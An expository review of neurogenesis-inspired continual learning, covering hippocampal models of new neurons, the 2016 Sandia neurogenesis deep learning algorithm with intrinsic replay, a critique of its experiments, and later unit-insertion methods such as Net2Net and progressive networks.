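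Wiskott and colleagues also calculated the readapted network's best weights for each environment directly, without letting the old weights influence the new ones. They acknowledged that step-by-step learning would probably have reduced this network's interference somewhat. Their model also left out sparse activity, in which few neurons respond at once. Activity in the dentate gyrus is sparse, and French had shown that sparseness reduces forgetting by itself.

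### Adding neurons or replacing them

Peter Appleby and Laurenz Wiskott put sparse activity into a model in 2009. Its dentate gyrus had more units than its input layer, and only one dentate unit responded to each pattern. They compared networks that changed existing connections, networks that replaced some of their units, and networks that added units and kept the old ones. Changing connections and replacing units both damaged old memories. Adding units eliminated the interference entirely, though the code in the first environment was somewhat coarser. The complete protection follows from the design, because the network stores each memory as the identity of a single frozen unit, which stands for the same pattern however many units are added.

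Appleby, Kempermann and Wiskott (2011), in *The Role of Additive Neurogenesis and Synaptic Plasticity*, repeated the comparison with more realistic inputs. They simulated grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves, and sent a virtual rat through a series of boxes one metre square. In each new box, the grids rotated and shifted, roughly as they do in real rats. Adding units again beat both changing connections and replacing units. A combined rule, which added units that were especially plastic while young and let some units die, did significantly better than any of the three alone. The best strategy was therefore less strict than freezing all old units and adding new ones for each environment.

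Other modellers assumed that new neurons take the place of old ones. Chambers and colleagues (2004), in *Simulated apoptosis/neurogenesis regulates learning and memory capabilities of adaptive neural networks*, trained networks on letters of the alphabet and replaced some neurons in the middle layer. According to the review *The adaptive significance of adult neurogenesis*, the networks then learned new letters faster and more accurately but recalled the old ones less well. Deisseroth and colleagues (2004) also modelled replacement and concluded that new neurons could help store memories and clear old ones, as Heimer reported in *Neurogenesis*.

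Wiskott and colleagues accepted that this would be a convincing role for new neurons if the brain does replace old ones, but they asked whether a simpler process could do the same job. If all the connections in a network weaken a little each time it learns something, old memories fade and make room for new ones without any new neurons.

The choice between the two kinds of model depends partly on whether the dentate gyrus grows during adulthood. Studies in the 1980s estimated that its number of neurons increases by 10% to 40% over that period, but critics questioned the counting methods. Wiskott and colleagues thought the evidence favoured growth, at least in young adults, but acknowledged that it was not conclusive.

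### Other explanations for the new neurons

New neurons may also help animals tell similar experiences apart through pattern separation, which means giving similar inputs less similar representations. Becker (2005) proposed that replacing neurons changes the code of the dentate gyrus over time, so that similar events on different occasions get different codes. Wiskott and colleagues noted that this directly contradicts their own proposal, in which the code has to stay stable. In Becker's model, the code can change because the brain retrieves memories through a pathway that bypasses the dentate gyrus.

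Aimone, Wiles and Gage (2006) suggested that new neurons record when things happened. Young neurons are easily excited and respond to many inputs. Events a few days apart would activate many of the same young neurons, which would link the memories. Weeks later those neurons would have matured and become more selective, and a younger group would respond to new events. On this theory, new neurons increase the overlap between memories from the same period, whereas most remedies for catastrophic forgetting are meant to reduce it.

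Animal experiments support the idea that new neurons help tell memories apart. The paper *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* cites several studies in which destroying or silencing new neurons made animals worse at distinguishing related memories, and one in which helping more new neurons survive improved this ability. But new neurons can also cause forgetting. When Akers and colleagues (2014) increased the birth of neurons in adult mice that had already learned to fear a place, the mice forgot the fear faster. This fits the replacement models better than the idea that new neurons protect old memories.

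Two models support the claim that new neurons reduce interference between memories, but they give opposite results on pattern separation. Finnegan and Becker (2015), in *Neurogenesis paradoxically decreases both pattern separation and memory interference*, found that new neurons reduced interference even though they made representations more alike. van der Meer and Grasman (2026), in *Sparse Firing and Connectivity in Neurogenesis Improve Pattern Separation and Memory*, used a related type of network and found better separation as well as much less interference. They attributed the improvement to two details of how the cells develop: mature cells rarely fire, and young cells have few connections.

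### Do adult humans grow new neurons?

Most of this evidence comes from rodents, and researchers have long disagreed about whether it applies to people. Eriksson and colleagues (1998) examined the brains of cancer patients who received a chemical that labels dividing cells, and found labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus. Spalding and colleagues (2013) estimated the age of neurons from the radioactive carbon that nuclear bomb tests had released into the atmosphere. They calculated that an adult gains about 700 neurons a day in each hippocampus.

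In 2018 two groups looked for young neurons in human brain tissue and reached opposite conclusions. Sorrells and colleagues found many in infants, fewer in children and none in adults. Boldrini and colleagues found thousands in people aged 14 to 79. Both groups searched for proteins that are typical of young neurons, and the dispute was largely about how far to trust these markers. The proteins can become undetectable after death or during long chemical preservation, and other kinds of cell sometimes contain them, so a search for them can miss young neurons or mistake other cells for young neurons.

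Dumitru and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei to look for the dividing cells that give rise to new neurons. They first identified these precursors in young children, then searched for similar cells in adolescents and adults. They found some in adults, but the numbers varied widely, and in some people the method detected few or none. This is strong evidence that the human brain can still produce neurons in adulthood, but it does not show how many survive or whether the dentate gyrus grows as a result. A low rate would be compatible with the hypothesis of Wiskott and colleagues, since their model needs few new units after the first environment. Their hypothesis would have more difficulty explaining healthy adults who produce no new neurons, unless those adults had stopped encountering anything new.

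## The neurogenesis deep learning algorithm of 2016

Wiskott and colleagues had added units to the single hidden layer of a linear autoencoder. Draelos, Miner and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, applied the same idea to a deep autoencoder in which any hidden layer can grow. In *Neurogenesis Deep Learning* (2016), they wanted to teach a trained network new classes of image when the old images were no longer available. Their co-author James Aimone had helped to propose ten years earlier that new neurons record when things happened.

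### Why deep layers might run short of features

A unit's incoming weights determine which pattern, or feature, it responds to. Early layers tend to learn features that many kinds of image share, while deeper layers learn features specific to the training classes. Draelos and colleagues cited experiments that copied layers from one trained network into another. Copying helped most when the two tasks were similar, and copying the specialised deeper layers could make the second network worse. Draelos and colleagues concluded that the deeper layers would probably perform worst on a class the network had never seen.

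The deep layers of an autoencoder are also narrow, so training keeps only the features that best describe the training images. These features may not describe other images. Training only on 1s and 7s, for instance, does little to make a network represent the closed curve of a 0.

Draelos and colleagues predicted that the early layers of a wide, broadly trained network would eventually have enough general features to need no new units, while its deepest layers might always benefit from more. Later studies of which layers forget test the underlying assumption more directly. Draelos and colleagues also admitted that the biological analogy is loose. Their autoencoder resembles the sensory areas of the cortex, which gain few neurons in adult mammals, more than it resembles the hippocampus.

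### Replay in a network of fixed size

*Learning Deep Belief Networks from Non-Stationary Streams* (Calandra, Raiko and colleagues, 2012) had dealt with the missing images without adding any units. It used a deep belief network, which learns how probable different inputs are and can therefore generate new ones. When a new digit arrived, the trained network generated images of the digits it had already learned, and a classifier attached to its last layer labelled them. The method then retrained the network and the classifier on the generated and new images together and discarded all the images. Memory use stayed constant because the method kept only the weights between rounds.

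The network started with 4s, 6s and 8s and learned the other seven digits one at a time. Its accuracy over all ten digits rose as it learned them, though a comparison network that kept every real image did better. The generated images also degraded when Calandra and colleagues trained a new network on 10,000 images from the old one and repeated this 100 times. The reconstruction error rose steadily, and by the end a person could no longer recognize the digits. Still, the hundredth network was almost as good a starting point for training a classifier as the original, so the images still contained useful information.

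Calandra and colleagues suggested extending their work by changing the network's structure during learning. Draelos and colleagues did this. They also noticed that a network able to learn all ten digits without growing must have had spare capacity when it knew only three, so they started with much smaller layers, which made their network more likely to need new units.

### Testing one level at a time

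The algorithm treats the autoencoder as a stack of levels, each consisting of an encoding layer and the decoding layer that reverses it. The main example has layers of 784, 200, 100, 75, 20, 75, 100, 200 and 784 units. Its first level turns 784 pixel values into 200 activations and back, and its fourth turns 75 activations into 20 and back. The original training builds the stack from the outside in. Level 1 learns to reproduce the image, level 2 learns to reproduce the 200 activations of level 1, and levels 3 and 4 follow the same pattern.

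To test level L, the algorithm sends an image through the first L encoding layers, then straight back through the matching L decoding layers, and compares the result with the original:

E_L(x) = ‖x − d₁(d₂(… d_L(e_L(… e₂(e₁(x))))))‖²

Here e₁ is the first encoding layer and d₁ is the decoding layer that returns an image. The double bars with the square stand for the usual sum of squared differences. (The index in the paper's own formula takes in one decoding layer too many, but the text and the step-by-step procedure both use L.)

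An image is an outlier if its error is above the threshold for that level. The user sets the threshold by looking at the errors on classes the network already knows. If 95% of the images from those classes had errors below 12, for example, 12 would be a reasonable choice.

The error at level 4 includes everything that levels 1 to 3 have lost, so a high error there may come from an earlier level. The algorithm therefore starts at level 1 and works on each level before testing the next. *Adaptive neural network management system* (Draelos and Aimone, 2021), a patent the team filed in 2015, describes another solution. It measures each level separately by comparing the level's input with its own reconstruction of that input. It also adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, so a few very poorly reconstructed images have less influence.

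### Adding units and training them

When a new class arrives, the algorithm first generates replay images of all the old classes, while the network is still unchanged. It then goes through the levels in order, starting with the one nearest the input:

1. Compute the error of every new-class image at this level and collect the outliers.
2. If the number of outliers is within the allowed limit, or the level has already gained its maximum number of new units, go to step 6.
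3. Add a batch of units and train the level on the outliers only. Change the encoder weights into the new units at the full learning rate and the decoder weights at a hundredth of that rate. Keep the old encoder weights frozen.
4. Train the whole level on the new class mixed with the replay images, changing all the weights at a hundredth of the full rate.
5. Return to step 1.
6. If the level has grown and is not the deepest, connect its new units to the next level with random weights. Train that next level on the new class and then on the mixture.
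7. Move to the next level.

Steps 3 and 4 detach the level and train it as a small autoencoder with one hidden layer, whose input is the output of the previous level. The old units contribute to the reconstruction during step 3, so the new units learn to reconstruct what the old ones miss. The candidate units of cascade-correlation also train on the remaining error. But step 3 uses no old images, so a new unit may also respond to them. As the two-weight example showed, such a unit can spoil old answers even if no old weight has changed.

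The paper is slightly inconsistent about the decoder's learning rate in step 3. The procedure uses a hundredth of the full rate for all decoder weights, but the accompanying text uses the reduced rate only for those leading out of old units, which suggests that the new units' decoder weights learn at the full rate. The text's version would let new units affect the reconstruction sooner.

The old encoder weights are frozen only during step 3. They change in step 4, but the learning rate is so low that a hundred updates move a weight only about as far as one full-rate update with the same gradient. The algorithm thus combines growth, temporary freezing, slow learning and replay, and any of these four could explain why the network keeps some of its old performance. It is therefore hard to credit the new units without an experiment that removes the other protections or applies them to a network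 that does not grow.

Growth at a level stops when few enough outliers remain or when the level reaches its limit on new units. In the second case, training moves to the next level even if many outliers remain. The procedure checks the limit before adding each batch, so a level with a limit of 25 that grows by ten at a time will end with 30 new units unless the programmer trims the last batch. The paper's text also requires at least one new unit in any level after one that has grown, but the procedure omits this rule.

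An earlier version of the algorithm, described in the conference poster *Neurogenic Deep Learning* (Draelos, Miner and colleagues, 2016), added units one at a time and also stopped growth at a level as soon as a new unit failed to reduce the number of outliers. This rule prevents the algorithm from adding its full allowance of units when they do not help, but a single unit that happened not to help could end growth too early.

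The user must choose an error threshold and a maximum number of new units for every level. The user must also set the number of outliers to tolerate, the batch size, the learning rate, the number of replay images and the length of each round of training. Draelos and colleagues did not try to optimise the number of replay images, and they wanted better ways to set the thresholds and the permitted number of outliers. These choices largely determine the network's final size, which is not fixed in advance.

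The algorithm adds units based only on how well the network reproduces each image, so this step needs no labels. Replay requires some labels because the algorithm keeps separate statistics for each class. In the experiments, all the training images of one class arrived together, so the algorithm did not have to detect where a new class began.

The patent's procedure builds a classifier by fine-tuning the whole autoencoder after new units are added, copying its encoder weights into the classifier and adding an output unit for the new class.

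### One growth step in numbers

Adding ten units to the first level of the 784-200-100-75-20 network requires 7,840 new encoder weights, because each unit receives all 784 pixel values. It also requires 7,840 new decoder weights, because each unit helps to reproduce all 784 pixels. The second level now has 210 inputs to encode and reproduce, and connecting the ten new ones to its 100 units takes another 1,000 weights in each direction.

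That comes to 17,680 new weights in a network that had 371,600, or about 5% more. New units are much cheaper in the deeper levels, where the neighbouring layers are narrow:

| Level that grows | Units at the start | New weights per added unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,768 |
| 2 | 100 | 550 |
| 3 | 75 | 240 |
| 4 | 20 | 150 |

These figures apply when the neighbouring layers have their original sizes, and they exclude each unit's one or two constants, called biases.

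The new units' links to the second level start with random weights, which cause damage immediately. Suppose an old image, such as a 7, produces an activation of 0.5 in each of the ten new units, and each random weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Each link then adds or subtracts 0.05, so the total input to each second-level unit typically shifts by about 0.16 in an unpredictable direction. Later levels receive the altered pattern, so the network's code for the 7 changes even though the network has learned nothing new about 7s.

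Replay has to repair the effects of both the random weights and step 6 of the procedure, which first trains the second level on the new class alone, with no mention of freezing weights or reducing the learning rate. This kind of sequential training causes forgetting. The paper's text mentions only training on all the classes together, which would be the safer version to program.

The poster's version set a new unit's weights into the next level to zero, so adding the unit did not affect that level's code until training changed the weights. Later methods generalized this precaution as function-preserving insertion. The 2016 paper used random weights instead and does not explain the change.

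In a follow-up at Sandia, *Continual Learning for Pattern Recognizers using Neurogenesis Deep Learning* (Harris, Fox and colleagues, 2021) combined the method with a ladder network, which adds noise to its encoding layers during training and learns to remove it. One such network learned 0s and 6s and was then trained on 9s, 8s, 1s and 3s. Its accuracy on the training images of all the classes so far fell from 98.7% to 25.2%, and it forgot the 6s completely. Harris and colleagues suspected that the new units had drastically changed the weights in the last encoding layers and made the network unstable. They did not test growth and the ladder design separately, so the ladder network itself may be part of the cause.

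### Replay from stored statistics

Intrinsic replay produces images of old classes without storing any. The network's deepest layer represents each image as a short code. Draelos and colleagues sample new codes that resemble those of a known class, and the decoder turns them into images. Aimone (2017), in *Hippocampus-inspired Adaptive Neural Algorithms*, described these images as "imagined" training samples. Robins's pseudopatterns, by contrast, came from random inputs, most of which look nothing like real data.

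For each class, the method encodes all the training images while they are still available and stores two things:

μ = the mean of the codes

C = the Cholesky factor of their covariance

The mean gives each deep unit's average activation for that class. The covariance records how the units vary, singly and in pairs. To generate an image, the method draws one random number per deep unit from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and puts them in a list z. It then computes:

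new image = decode(μ + Cz)

The Cholesky factor is a kind of square root of the covariance. It is the standard deviation when there is a single unit, and when there are several it is a triangular table of numbers that gives the covariance when multiplied by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped). The factor is used to turn independent random numbers into numbers that vary together as the real codes did.

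Two deep units are enough to show this. Suppose the first has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, the second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, and their covariance is 2. The Cholesky factor has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), so a new code is:

first unit = 5 + 2z₁

second unit = 3 + z₁ + z₂

If the random draws are z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −1, the code is (6, 2.5). Because z₁ appears in both lines, the two activations tend to rise and fall together. Sampling the units independently would lose this link and could produce combinations that no real digit has.

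With 20 units in the deepest layer, the method stores 230 numbers per class: 20 for the mean and 210 for the triangular factor. A single image takes 784. Storage grows with the square of the layer's width, but even 50 units require only 1,325 numbers per class, fewer than in two images. Computing the factor takes about n³/6 operations for n units, or about 1,300 for n = 20, and the method does this once per class on a trained network.

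The usual Cholesky routine fails if a deep unit has exactly the same activation for every image in a class, or if the class has no more images than the layer has units. Draelos and Aimone used a modified routine that handles these cases by drawing random numbers only for the directions in which the codes vary.

### What the statistics leave out

These 230 numbers describe a class fully only if its codes follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions. Ordinary autoencoder training does not ensure this. People write 7 with or without a bar, for example, and the two styles might form separate clusters. If one deep unit has an activation of −1 for every plain 7 and 1 for every barred 7, and the two styles are equally common, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. About 38% of the samples from a Gaussian with that mean and variance fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where no real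 7 lies. The decoder was not trained on such codes and may return a blend of the two styles or something that is not a digit.

Other shapes cause similar trouble. If the codes of a class lie along a curve, for example, many samples will fall off it. Rare styles have little influence on the mean and covariance, so replay may seldom produce them. The network can then lose these styles while keeping typical examples of the class.

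Draelos (2024) later changed this part of the method in *Continual Learning with Neurogenesis*. The new version alternates between training the autoencoder and fitting a set of Gaussians to its codes, so the codes and the statistics adapt to each other. The current classifier then screens the generated images before the network trains on them. The classifier reached 93.8% accuracy on all ten digits after learning them two at a time. The new version also changed the network and the way it grows, so one cannot tell from the score how much the better replay contributed.

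A more general limit is that replay cannot restore detail the decoder lost in earlier rounds of learning. Each replay image is both the input and the target in training, so any detail the decoder has lost is also missing from the target. Replay can therefore preserve only the network's present ability to reproduce a class.

The stored statistics also go out of date. They describe the codes the network produced when it learned the class, but each new class changes the encoder and decoder and may add units to the deepest layer. A mean of 20 numbers does not fit a layer that has grown to 25 units. Encoding the replay images with the enlarged network and computing new statistics from them could fix this, but the published procedure has no such step. Each update would also compute statistics from images that were themselves generated from earlier statistics. In a run that starts with 1s and 7s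 and adds the other digits one at a time, the statistics for 1 would go through several such rounds. Calandra and colleagues' chain of 100 networks suggests that a few rounds might do little harm, though their images came from a different kind of network.

### Cost and the lifetime of a model

The team also had a practical reason to extend an existing network. James, Dixon and colleagues, in *Hardware Acceleration of Adaptive Neural Algorithms*, reported on the wider project at Sandia, which aimed to detect security threats that change faster than people can retrain detection systems. Draelos and colleagues expressed the value of a model as:

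U = B − C_M/τ − C_P

B is the benefit to the user, C_M is the cost of building the model, τ is how long the model stays useful, and C_P is the cost of running it. If a model costs $100,000 to build and lasts two years, that is $50,000 a year. If spending another $20,000 to adapt it keeps it useful for four years, the yearly cost drops to $30,000.

They argued that most of the computation in large networks goes into building them. A network with N units has on the order of N² weights. If it needs about N² training examples, and every example requires work on every weight, training takes on the order of N⁴ operations. Running the finished network on one input takes only about N². Doubling the number of units would therefore multiply the operations needed for training by 16, but those needed for each use by only four.

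This is a good reason to keep using a trained network, but it applies equally to methods that never add units. Calandra and colleagues' fixed-size network also learned new digits without the old images. Adding units slightly increases the computation needed each time the network is used, because each new unit brings more weights.

Draelos and colleagues acknowledged that growth and replay need extra processing, but they expected this to increase computation by only a constant factor and to require far less than repeated retraining on the original data. Whether the factor stays constant depends on how much the network replays. With 1,000 images for each old digit, a network that starts with two digits needs 2,000 replay images for its first new digit and 9,000 for its last. Keeping the total fixed would limit the computation but leave fewer images for each class.

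They also suggested an alternative to adding units, in which a larger network of fixed size keeps some of its units at a low learning rate until new classes arrive. Someone would have to guess from the start how many spare units the network needs, but their connections would already be in place when the new classes arrived.

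## What the 2016 experiments showed

Draelos and colleagues compared growing networks with fixed networks that started at the size the growing ones reached. They had suggested keeping some of a fixed network's units in reserve for later classes as an alternative, but they did not test this. One experiment used handwritten digits, and a larger one used digits and letters. In both, they measured how well the networks reproduced images, not how well they classified them.

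### Ten digits, one at a time

The researchers started the MNIST experiment with the digits 1 and 7 to leave the network with a lot to learn. They thought this pair might have the fewest features of any, and an autoencoder trained on it reproduced unfamiliar digits less well than one trained on 4s, 6s and 8s, the digits Calandra and colleagues had started with. The hidden layers had 200, 100, 75 and 20 units, making them about a fifth the size of those in a well-known autoencoder by Hinton and Salakhutdinov.

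The other digits arrived in the order 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9. Four networks learned them:

| Network | Size at the start | Intrinsic replay | Reproduction of all ten digits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Final size of the network grown without replay | No | Barely better than before the new digits |
| Growing | 200-100-75-20 | No | Little or no better |
| Fixed | Final size of the network grown with replay | Yes | Clearly better, but poor on early digits |
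| Growing | 200-100-75-20 | Yes | Slightly better again, and good on early digits |

Replay made a larger difference than adding units. Without replay, neither network did much better on the ten digits than the original network, which had seen only 1s and 7s. Both networks improved with replay, and the growing one did better than the fixed one. The paper plots the errors but gives no values in the text, saying only that growth "slightly outperforms" the fixed network.

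The reconstructed images show a clearer difference. The fixed network with replay often turned an old digit into one it had learned more recently. It could still reproduce 6s after learning 8s, but did worse on older digits. The growing network could reproduce 0s, the first digit it had added, throughout the experiment. In their poster, Draelos and colleagues described the fixed network as good on new digits and poor at retaining the original ones. An average over all ten digits partly hides such a difference.

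The text reports no repeated runs of this comparison and only one order of digits, so a small margin could depend on the random starting weights or on which digits came last. Harris and colleagues later used an autoencoder to group similar digits, and it put 1, 4, 7 and 9 together. The 2016 sequence ended with 9, so the last round of training may have refreshed features that the network also uses to recognize 1s and 7s. A different order could have widened or removed the margin.

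### Differences other than growth

Each fixed network had the same final size as the growing network it was compared with, so size alone cannot explain why one did better. But the two were also trained differently. According to the poster by Draelos and colleagues, the team retrained the whole fixed autoencoder for each new digit. They trained the growing network level by level, gave it extra training on the images it reproduced worst, and froze its old encoder weights while the new units first learned. Any of these steps could have helped it retain the old digits.

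A closer control would be a network that starts at the final size, leaves some units unused and later trains them with the same steps as the growing network's new units. If it did as well as the growing network, the benefit would come from protecting old units and having fresh ones available, regardless of when those were added. Draelos and colleagues accepted this possibility.

The poster also gives a different learning rate for the mixed training on new and replayed images, the full rate instead of a hundredth of it, yet it reports the same pattern of results. If both descriptions are accurate, the growing network did not need the slower rate to retain old digits. But the two documents may describe the same runs, in which case one of them gives the wrong learning rate.

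Without replay, the training after the brief freeze presumably used only the new digit, so it could overwrite what the freeze had protected. None of the four networks kept its old weights frozen permanently, so the poor result for growth without replay does not show that new units are useless on their own.

Growth without replay improved reconstructions that used only the first few levels, probably because the algorithm trains each level to reproduce its own input. Retraining a whole autoencoder, by contrast, optimizes only the final output, so an encoding layer and its matching decoding layer need not work well without the deeper layers between them.

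### From digits to letters

The larger experiment used NIST Special Database 19, a collection of handwritten digits and letters. Draelos and colleagues shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 but did not standardise the size or position of the characters, so these varied much more than in MNIST. The network started with hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and 50 units and learned all ten digits first. It then learned 52 classes of letters one at a time, capitals before lower case, each set in alphabetical order.

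The fixed network began with lower errors on most classes because it already had its full number of units. By the end of training, the growing network had a lower error than the fixed one on all 62 classes. It also reproduced every class, including the ten digits, better than it had at the start. The text gives no error values.

Whether the networks replayed real or generated images is unclear. In the methods section, the team explains that it replayed real training images so that the quality of generated ones would not complicate the test. In the results section, it calls the same procedure intrinsic replay, which would mean generated images. Real images are more likely, because the team gives an explicit reason for using them.

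If the networks did replay real images, we can learn less about forgetting from this experiment than from the digit experiment, because replaying enough real images should have protected the fixed network too. Its higher errors might then be due more to how it was trained than to forgetting. The paper doesn't include a network of the same size trained on all 62 classes from the start, which would have shown how low the errors could go.

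### Fewer new units over time

The growing network added more units for early letters than for later ones. For M, it added new units at every level. W also had a high error at the start, but by the time the network was trained on it, the features learned from earlier letters were largely sufficient to represent it.

Alphabetical order alone could have caused some of this decline, because many lower-case letters, such as c, o and s, look like their capitals, and the capitals all came first. Draelos and colleagues therefore repeated the growth experiment with 20 random orders of the letters and averaged the number of units added at each step. Growth slowed in these runs too, so the decline was not limited to alphabetical order. The published result for the random orders covers only the number of new units, so it does not show whether the growing network's lower error also holds across orders.

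The hand-set thresholds may also favour simple characters. Because the reconstruction error is summed over all pixels, characters with more ink can have larger errors even if each pixel is equally accurate. Suppose the output is off by 0.3 at every inked pixel and correct elsewhere. A letter with 100 inked pixels then has a total squared error of 9, and one with 200 has an error of 18. With a threshold of 12, only the second counts as an outlier. M may therefore have needed new units partly because of its long strokes. The paper does not report how the results change with other thresholds.

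### Reconstruction and memory

The W result also shows a problem with using reconstruction error to measure forgetting. The network learned to reproduce Ws reasonably well before it had trained on any, so it might also reproduce an old class well by using features learned from later classes, even if it had lost some of what it first learned. One could check this by leaving one class out of training entirely and comparing its error with that of a class learned early. The digit experiment is more convincing evidence about forgetting, because the fixed network visibly turned old digits into newer ones and the growing network mostly did not.

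A low reconstruction error does not guarantee correct classification either. Closing the top of a handwritten 4 can make it look like a 9. If this changes only five pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, it adds at most 5 to the error. An image can therefore have an error below a threshold of 12 and still look like the wrong digit.

The team had tested classification in an earlier experiment, described in Draelos and Aimone's patent. A network trained on 1s and 7s grew as it learned other digits, with intrinsic replay of the old ones. It classified digits slightly better than a fixed-size network that was as large as the grown one and learned the digits in the same order with the same kind of replay. A third network of the same size, trained on all the digits at once, did best. The ranking agrees with the 2016 results, but the patent's text gives no accuracy figures.

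The patent gives the network's final size, which the 2016 paper shows only in a graph. The three encoding layers grew from 300, 250 and 200 units to 476, 300 and 340, an increase of 49% in units and about 72% in weights. The deepest layer became wider than the layer before it, so the network no longer narrowed steadily towards the middle. Some of the improvement over the original network could come from having more units for the code, so the comparison with the fixed network of the same size is important.

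### Where growth should stop

Draelos and colleagues expected early layers to stop growing once a network had trained broadly enough. They compared their own networks, whose initial training was narrow, to a young animal's visual system, which has seen only a small part of what it will eventually see. They also predicted that networks would need new units less often if the data changed gradually instead of switching to an entirely new class.

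The experiments support only part of this. Growth slowed as the network learned more letters, which is consistent with its features becoming more general. But by M, the first layer still needed new units, although it had 1,000 units and had trained on all ten digits. In the patent's experiment, the first layer gained 176 units and the deepest gained 140, though the deepest grew more in proportion to its size. Testing the prediction would require a network initially trained on far more varied images. The team hoped to try natural colour images, since both of its data sets contained grey characters on blank backgrounds.

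### Follow-up work at Sandia

The next step was to use the method in image classifiers. Curran and Jung (2017), in *Applying Neurogenesis Deep Learning to Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose units, called filters, each apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. They had not yet added any filters, but they turned a trained classifier into an autoencoder and measured its reconstruction errors layer by layer. The errors were significantly larger for new classes, so they could help detect when a network needs more filters. The errors also rose in deeper layers, though losses carried over from earlier layers could explain this.

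No independent team appears to have repeated the 2016 comparison. The closest test is a 2021 study by Harris and colleagues, in which a growing ladder network's accuracy fell to 25.2%. They also tested three other methods on the same digits. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Latent replay stores activations from an earlier layer and replays them instead of images. Learning without forgetting labels the new data with the old network's answers and trains on those labels too.

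| Method | New digit, after adding one | All six digits, starting from 1 and 7 | All six digits, starting from 0 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing ladder network | 92.2% | 72.3% | 25.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Latent replay | 98.0% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 73.0% | 78.7% | 78.8% |

The figures are accuracies on training images, and the first column averages 16 tests. The growing network performed fairly well with one new digit but much worse with four in a row. Harris and colleagues had expected it to forget nothing and were surprised that it retained less than the other methods even though it expanded much more.

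The researchers blamed instability for the network's collapse, but missing replay is another possible cause. Their list of steps does not include intrinsic replay, though it allows the incoming data to contain some old classes. If the network mostly trained without old examples, its collapse would fit the 2016 finding that adding units without replay works poorly.

The growing ladder network also used about seven times as much memory as the other methods. Harris and colleagues had expected about three times as much, because a ladder network contains two encoders and a decoder. Training time was similar for all four methods. The growing network's main advantage was that it could detect a new class by itself, whereas the others needed a person to signal that one had arrived.

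Draelos's improved 2024 method did much better on a longer sequence. A classifier learned 0 and 1 first and then the other digits in pairs. For each new pair, the method added three filters or units to every layer and six numbers to the code used for replay. Because growth followed this schedule, it did not depend on an error threshold. The old weights stayed frozen while the new ones learned features of the new digits. The classifier then trained on the new digits and generated images of the old ones.

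The network's accuracy on all the digits learned so far went from 99.8% with two digits to 98.1%, 95.9%, 96.1% and finally 93.8% with all ten. Part of this decline comes from the growing number of classes to choose between. The final accuracy is still far above the 19.9% that van de Ven and colleagues got from ordinary sequential training, though they used a different network. The method therefore avoided most of the usual loss without keeping any old images. Draelos did not show results for a fixed network of the same final size with the same replay, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the new units contributed.

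## Other ways to add or protect capacity, 2015 to 2021

Neurogenesis deep learning linked new units to the next level with random weights, which disturbed the network's codes for old images until replay repaired them. A year earlier, *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) described a method that avoids this disturbance by enlarging trained networks without changing their outputs. Adding units in this way is known as function-preserving insertion.

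### Adding units without changing the output

The simplest way to add a unit without changing the network's output is to set its outgoing weights to zero, as Draelos and colleagues had done in their poster. Suppose an old hidden unit has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2 to the output. A new unit with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0 contributes nothing, so the total stays at 1.2.

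Chen and colleagues copied an existing unit instead. The copy has the same incoming weights as the original, so both have an activation of 2. Each gets half the original outgoing weight, or 0.3, so each contributes 0.6 and the total is still 1.2. If a unit is copied until there are c identical units, each gets 1/c of the original outgoing weight.

Identical units receive identical corrections during training, so they might never learn different features. Chen and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the copied units, unless training already involved enough randomness to separate them. With the noise, the enlarged network only approximately matches the old one.

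Setting a new unit's outgoing weights to zero causes a different problem. Gradient descent changes the unit's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weights, so the incoming weights can't change until the outgoing ones have. If both start at zero, the unit never learns. *GradMax* (2022) sets the incoming weights to zero instead and chooses the outgoing weights, within a fixed total size, to make the first gradients as large as possible. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) reports that new weights starting at zero could not compete with trained ones in a network that was also being pruned. Random starting weights worked better there because training had to turn the disturbance they caused into something useful.

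Function-preserving insertion leaves the output unchanged only at the moment of insertion. In the two-weight example with frozen weights, even if the outgoing weight of the added unit that computes x₁ starts at 0, training on B still moves it to −0.5, which makes the answer for A wrong.

Chen and colleagues were trying to save training time, not to prevent forgetting. They trained an image classifier with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, widened it to full size and continued training on the same images. The widened network reached the same accuracy as a full-sized network trained from scratch, but sooner, and it learned faster than a network widened with random weights.

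They wrote that it was always "safe" to keep training every weight after insertion, whereas cascade-correlation had to freeze its old units. That is reasonable if the old examples stay in the training data, as they did in these experiments, but it doesn't hold for a network that moves on to a new task without them.

Chen and colleagues also inserted whole layers that at first pass their input on unchanged. This works with units that turn negative sums into zero, because doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that the method fails with two common S-shaped functions, the sigmoid and tanh.

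### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, protected old tasks permanently by giving every task its own network, or column. They train the first column on task 1 and freeze it. For task 2 they add a second column with random weights, and each of its layers after the first hidden one receives signals from the previous layer of both columns. In general, the activations of layer i in column k are:

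hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σⱼ Uᵢ⁽ᵏʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)

The sum runs over the older columns, from j = 1 to k − 1. W holds the weights within the new column, U holds the sideways weights from column j, and f turns negative sums into zero. Training on task k changes only the new column's W and U.

Each old column computes the same outputs for a given input as it did before the network grew, because its weights are frozen and it receives no connections from newer columns. Each column also has its own outputs, so a new unit can't spoil an old answer as the x₁ unit did. However, the network needs a task label at test time to select the right column.

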